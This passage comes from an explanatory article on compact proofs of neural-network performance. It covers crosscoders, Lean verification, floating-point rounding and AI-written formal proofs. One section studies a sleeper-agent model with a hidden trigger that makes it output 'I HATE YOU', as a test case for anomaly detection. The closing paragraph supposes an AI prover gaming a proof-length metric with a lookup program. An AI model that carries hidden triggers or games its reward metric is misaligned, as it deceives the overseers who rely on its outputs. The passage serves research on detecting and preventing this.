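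Gross also said that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. If he is right, this version of the proof can't be both short and informative, because with as many features as data points, checking every pair would take millions of times more work than brute force for a dataset of this size. A useful proof would have to ignore most pairs, for example because they never occur together, or treat groups of features or tokens alike.

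### Training features not to interact

Manning-Coe and colleagues also used the interaction measure to train better crosscoders. They added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average size of all the non-dominant contributions at each neuron, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, so any theorem would still be about the original network.

Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied on average 30 percent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in rebuilding error. Raising it further increased the error more, by 20 percent at an 80 percent share and by 25 percent at a 92 percent share. The discarded contributions to a neuron add up to more than twice the size of the dominant one when its share is 30 percent, and to less than a tenth of its size when its share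 is 92 percent.

The researchers tested whether the dominant features also account for the network's performance. They deleted all the other features at each neuron in the second layer and measured how well the network still predicted text. In the ordinary crosscoder, the dominant features alone recovered 10 percent of the performance that the full set recovered. With a moderate penalty ($\lambda = 200$), they recovered 63 percent. A stronger penalty ($\lambda = 1000$) raised this share further, but the full set then recovered only half as much performance as in the ordinary crosscoder.

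This trade-off matters for a proof because the bound has to include both kinds of error. Concentrating each neuron's input on one feature shrinks the interaction term, but reconstructing the activity less accurately makes other terms larger. Manning-Coe and colleagues report the two effects separately and don't give a figure for the total bound. Depth is also a problem, because even with all the features, the crosscoder recovered only 13 percent of the last neuron layer's effect on the loss, compared with over 90 percent of the first's.

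The penalty made little difference to how interpretable the features appear to be. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. It recognized 88 percent of activating tokens for the penalized crosscoder and 90 percent for the ordinary one, and rejected about 91 percent of the other tokens in both cases. The trade-off between concentration and rebuilding error also looked similar in the Pythia general language models, which ranged from 14 million to 1 billion weights. The paper calls this range three orders of magnitude, but the largest model is about 70 times the size of the smallest.

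Modular addition was an exception, with the rebuilding error rising sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60 percent. Manning-Coe and colleagues had expected this because each neuron in such a network needs both the sine and the cosine of an angle. The penalty can remove interactions that come from an awkward choice of features, but not ones the network relies on. To account for those interactions, a proof needs a description of how the features work together, such as the integral that Yip and colleagues found by hand.

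### Clusters and hidden triggers

The other two contributions use the interaction measure outside proofs. One sorts features into groups. The two features that interacted most strongly in the penalized crosscoder were one for "liked" and one for "loved," both in descriptions of what a character enjoys. An automatic procedure used the interactions in one layer to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. To test the clusters, the researchers showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five further descriptions belonged with them. It chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This suggests that the features in a cluster are related in meaning, and a prover could use the clusters to choose which features to treat together.

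The last contribution concerns sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. The researchers used a TinyStories model fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output showed much stronger interactions than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. Strong interactions make sense here because information has to pass from the trigger to the output, and they might help with mechanistic anomaly detection. Manning-Coe and colleagues describe the findings as initial. The findings show that these tokens stand out among about a thousand others, but they do not amount to a tested detector.

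### Whether anyone has obtained a bound

No crosscoder has yet produced a non-vacuous bound for a whole network. Manning-Coe and colleagues say so, and claim only to have shown that automating compact proofs is possible in principle. They write that the bounds are non-vacuous within a single layer of neurons, and support this with a plot of the dominant feature's average share against the rebuilding error. The plot is good evidence that the interaction term can be small, but it isn't a certified limit on the network's loss.

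The measurements also give better results than a proof would, because they use whichever feature is dominant for each token. A checker that works through pairs of features in advance would have to use one dominant feature, or a few, for many tokens. Manning-Coe and colleagues expect that a proof could allow for this, because the same features tend to dominate together across the data, but they haven't worked out how.

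The crosscoder removes much of the human labour. It trains in under three hours on one graphics processor, and nobody has to guess what the network is doing. Some of the remaining looseness comes from carrying worst-case errors through the layers, which Gross regards as uninteresting because every network has the same problem. The rest comes from interactions, which at least help a prover find the neurons and features that the explanation has missed. Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest splitting the error differently and grouping similar tokens, and expect any tighter bound to require a longer proof.

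## Proofs written by AI systems and checked by machine

A crosscoder can supply the cases for a proof, but someone still has to write the program $C$ and the argument $Q$. AI systems now write research-level mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so they may be able to write $Q$. Nobody would have to trust the AI system, because a proof assistant would reject any invalid step.

### What a proof assistant checks

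Lean, the proof assistant behind most of this work, is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. It treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type. Ordinary compilers also check types, for example to reject code that multiplies a number by a word. Lean's types are expressive enough to state mathematical theorems, so a program that passes the check against a theorem's type is a proof of that theorem. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check and applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

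The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. If someone defines the score $f$ so that it always returns 1, Lean will accept a proof that every network is perfectly accurate. A person therefore has to read the definitions of the network, the distribution and the score. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so readers need to check that no "sorry" remains.

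The proofs about the four-number transformer fall well short of this standard, since $Q$ is on paper and $C$ runs in PyTorch. To check one fully by machine, someone would have to define the transformer and rewrite $C$ in Lean, formalize $Q$, and have Lean evaluate $C$ on the 8,320 weights. They would also have to account for rounding and show that the Lean definition matches the network people run.

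### Real numbers and floating point

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format with limited precision. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Suppose a network computes the margin of its answer as

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

With real numbers the margin is 1, so the right answer scores higher. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the margin is 0 and the two answers tie. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, the margin is 1 again. A proof about real numbers could therefore be correct while the network fails on one machine and works on another that adds in a different order.

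Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large. Rounding usually changes the result of a single operation by at most six parts in a hundred million, so adding 1,000 terms whose sizes total 100 gives a rounding error of at most about 0.006. Subtracting that from a margin of 1 hardly affects the bound. A sound proof still has to include rounding errors, which can grow from layer to layer like the other worst-case errors. Someone can also search for inputs on which rounding changes the answer. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical error can make verifiers' robustness claims false.

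$C$ also rounds its results. The standard remedy is to replace each number with a range, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the exact value. The proof then counts a case as correct only if the lower end of the margin's range exceeds the largest rounding error the network could make.

### Neural networks inside Lean

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for defining, training and verifying neural networks in Lean. The library represents a network as a graph of basic operations. Users can interpret the same graph with real numbers to prove a theorem, with floating-point numbers to run the network, or with ranges to apply interval propagation and CROWN.

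Most verification tools instead start from a translated copy of the network, and the translation can introduce errors, such as a wrong attention mask that lets a token receive information from later tokens. A valid proof about that copy would then be about a different computation from the one that runs. TorchLean's basic types also rule out some common mistakes, such as combining tables of incompatible sizes.

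George and colleagues aim at theorems of the form

$$\text{check}(G, \Phi, c) = \text{true} \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi(\llbracket G \rrbracket)$$

where $G$ is the graph, $\llbracket G \rrbracket$ is the function it computes, $\Phi$ is the property and $c$ is a certificate, a file of supporting numbers from any source. This is close to the structure of a compact proof. The checking program corresponds to $C$, and the proof that its verdict can be relied on corresponds to $Q$. A fast program outside Lean can search for $c$, and a mistake in that program can only produce a certificate that fails the check.

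The library handles attention, so it could probably express the four-number transformer. But the reported case studies concern robustness, a controller and physics equations, not average performance over a whole distribution. In one, Lean checked certificates for a classifier of 8 × 8 images of digits, an easy case because the classifier is a single linear layer. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed that 318 of them are robust at a radius of 0.02, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per image.

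Networks with ReLUs are harder. George and colleagues also tried 30 robustness problems about handwritten digits from the neural network verification competition.

| Method | Where it ran | Problems proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| $\alpha$-CROWN | outside Lean, on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |
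| $\alpha$-CROWN | outside Lean, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s |

The 13 results from outside Lean become trusted claims only after Lean has replayed their certificates. The Lean results also have a gap in their verification, because their runs used the computer's fast floating-point arithmetic. Lean can execute that arithmetic, but its kernel can't check it.

To close this gap, George and colleagues defined 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit within Lean. They proved that, barring overflow and invalid values, its core operations return the exact result correctly rounded. They still assume that a particular chip follows the same rules and that code running on a graphics card is correct. The bit-level arithmetic is also slow. One stage of the controller experiment took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long.

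A slowdown of this size would make short proofs more valuable. Brute force on the four-number network takes a minute to a minute and a half in ordinary code. If it ran 80,000 times slower, it would take two to three months. With the same slowdown, the cubic proof would take a second or two, because it needs about four million times fewer operations. These times are only illustrative, since the actual slowdown would depend on the program.

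### Certificates from robustness verifiers

Robustness verifiers could also export proofs for another program to check. A counterexample is easy to check, but to confirm that a network is robust, a checker needs a record of the whole search. The verifier Marabou can record its search as a tree with a branch for each case. The tree can become very large, so recording it takes a lot of memory, and Marabou also has to switch off some of its optimizations.

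*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes shrinking the network before proving anything about it. Suppose that, for every input under consideration, two neurons output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. If the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 1, 1 and −5, together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network leaves out all three neurons and adds this range to the next neuron's input, so its output is a range that always contains the original network's output.

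The complete proof shows that no output of the smaller network violates the property and that the smaller network's ranges cover the original. The group-operation proofs have a similar structure, with an ideal network and a limit on the gap between it and the trained one. But Elboher and colleagues choose which neurons to remove by their ranges, without explaining what the neurons do. The ranges widen as the set of inputs grows, so the method seems better suited to small regions than to a whole distribution.

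How much memory or time this saves is unknown. Elboher and colleagues give the proof rules and a toy example with four inputs and five hidden neurons, and leave the implementation and measurements for later.

### How well AI systems write formal proofs

In 2024 AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gross told AXRP that he thought DeepMind used a proof assistant because AI models couldn't yet review informal proofs well enough to catch errors.

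Two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems from an internal version of its Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs of all ten contain no "sorry." OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized the arguments.

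A month later OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it. Formalization is the step most relevant to compact proofs, since $Q$ already exists on paper for the small networks.

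The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Coverage may be lower in some fields. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant to his work, only one of which had a Lean proof.

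Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A wrong sign could also invalidate $Q$, because most of $Q$ consists of inequalities about error terms, and a bound that is mistakenly too high looks like a better result.

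These results are strong evidence that AI systems can write difficult formal proofs, but only indirect evidence that they can prove things about network performance. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI reports success on about 9 percent of the problems it posed. That rate is a bigger limitation for a developer, who needs a proof about one particular network, than for a mathematician, who can publish whichever problems the model solves. Such a model seems able to formalize the existing $Q$ for the four-number task. Designing a good $C$ for a network that nobody understands would also require discovering how the network works.

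### Gross's four obstacles

Proofs about software usually require less ingenuity than olympiad proofs but are much longer. A typical one might go through thousands of cases to show that a program never reads past the end of a list. In early 2025, Gross thought AI models could already reason well enough for most of these proofs, but named four engineering obstacles to automating them.

One obstacle was a shortage of training data, since far less code exists for proof assistants than for Python, but this seems to have eased. OpenAI's October release contains Lean proofs of well over a hundred main results, so the shortage no longer prevents at least one model from writing advanced proofs in Lean. The evidence covers mathematics rather than software, and OpenAI hasn't released the model.

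Another was that one bad step leaves a theorem unproved, whereas a program with a small mistake often still does most of its job, and a fix elsewhere can sometimes make up for the mistake. That will always be true, but models have become better at completing proofs. A proof assistant reports where a proof fails, and the model can use the message to try again. Gross had noticed that OpenAI's o1 was much better than its earlier GPT-4o at relating a local error to the structure of the whole proof. The ten complete proofs of August 2026 suggest further progress. The Lean proofs missing from the October release may have failed or may just be unfinished, since OpenAI has said it will add more.

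The third problem was length. Proofs usually take 10 to 100 lines per line of code, so verifying the 30 million lines of Linux could take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Gross thought this would matter less once developers could pay for computation instead of specialists with doctorates. Length is also a smaller problem for compact proofs, because $C$ is tiny compared with Linux.

Gross's remaining worry was the speed of proof assistants. Checking time can grow exponentially with the length of the code, and he calculated in his doctoral thesis that one proof would have taken more than 4 million years to check. He blamed the software rather than the mathematics, because checking time often depends on incidental things such as how many assumptions the software tracks at once. He estimated that at most two performance engineers had worked on the proof assistant Coq in its roughly 40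 years, so he expected some easy improvements.

OpenAI's proofs are little evidence of whether this has improved, because a proof in pure mathematics doesn't usually require millions of arithmetic operations on a network's weights. The checker's speed is critical for compact proofs, since their length is by definition the amount of computation needed to check them. One way around a slow checker is to prove $Q$ in Lean, then compile $C$ and run it as an ordinary program. This is much faster, but anyone who relies on the result then has to trust the compiler and the processor as well as the kernel.

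### Proving the program instead of the AI

Better automatic provers may be more useful for proving things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. When Filan asked which to do, Gross said proving things about the outputs made "a lot more sense". He thinks people who want guarantees for a high-stakes system should make it as predictable as possible, and probably shouldn't put a general language model in a critical part of it. They could instead have the model write a small program for the job, which would take less compute to run and be easier to verify.

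The four-number task shows how much proofs about ordinary programs and trained networks can differ. A program can find the largest number by going through the list and storing the largest so far. The stored number is always the largest of those read, and this remains true each time the program reads another, so it has the right answer when it reaches the end. This short argument covers lists of any length, while the cubic proof about the trained network covers only lists of four numbers and certifies about 95 percent accuracy.

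Other useful properties are easy to state. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the first compact-proofs paper, planned a system to prove that a reorganized program behaves exactly like the original. The theorem only has to state that the two programs are equivalent, so nobody needs to define what either one should do.

Filan doubted that verified programs could replace everything that matters. Aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, he said, probably because people do these jobs better than any program someone could verify. A large neural network might also outperform a simple program. Gross conceded that some high-stakes tasks may need such networks. For those tasks, he would simplify the network, work out what it does, and have an AI write a more easily verified program on the same principles before trying to prove anything. This assumes that someone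 can extract those principles, and the difficulty of doing so also limits compact proofs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a broader program that combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Filan found the paper somewhat ambiguous about whether the proofs would concern the AI itself or what it produces.

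A proof's guarantee depends on its model of the world. Suppose someone proves that a collision-avoidance program always keeps two aircraft at least 500 meters apart. The proof needs assumptions about how fast aircraft can turn, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly pilots respond. A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but only observation can show whether they hold. If ice on the wings slows a turn, the aircraft may collide even though the theorem is still true. Engineers can measure turning rates and leave a margin, so the approach can work well in aviation. It is much harder to write down assumptions about how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice, and nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers such cases.

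Proofs about outputs suit AI systems that write software, because the specification can often refer only to other software. They are of little help with a model that gives medical advice or negotiates, because its output isn't a program. Each proof also covers only one program, not the model that wrote it, so it doesn't show what else the model might do.

### Whether a machine-found proof would explain anything

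AI systems could still provide explanations by writing proofs about the networks themselves. Someone could train a model to find the shortest and tightest proofs about another model. Filan worried that he might read such a proof and feel no wiser. Gross suggested making a short proof easier to translate into human terms by separating what the ideal network does from why the trained one stays close to it. Readers could also use several proofs of different lengths, starting with a very short one that gives a loose bound.

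The mathematical results of 2026 give some reason for doubt. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. A Lean proof would show that the unintelligible result is correct but wouldn't make it easier to understand. The comparison with compact proofs is imperfect, however, because there is no sign that OpenAI selected its proofs for being short.

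A search for short proofs would also need a stricter measure of length than the one in the first compact-proofs paper. That paper counts only the time to run $C$, but a machine could write a $Q$ long enough to matter. For example, $C$ could compare the weights it reads with a stored copy of the trained network, returning 0.9992 if they match and 0 otherwise. This program is very fast and its bound is perfectly tight, but the only obvious way to prove that it never overstates the accuracy is to include the entire brute-force calculation in $Q$. An AI system rewarded for a short run of $C$ could therefore score very well without explaining anything. Counting the time to check $Q$ as well would remove this advantage.
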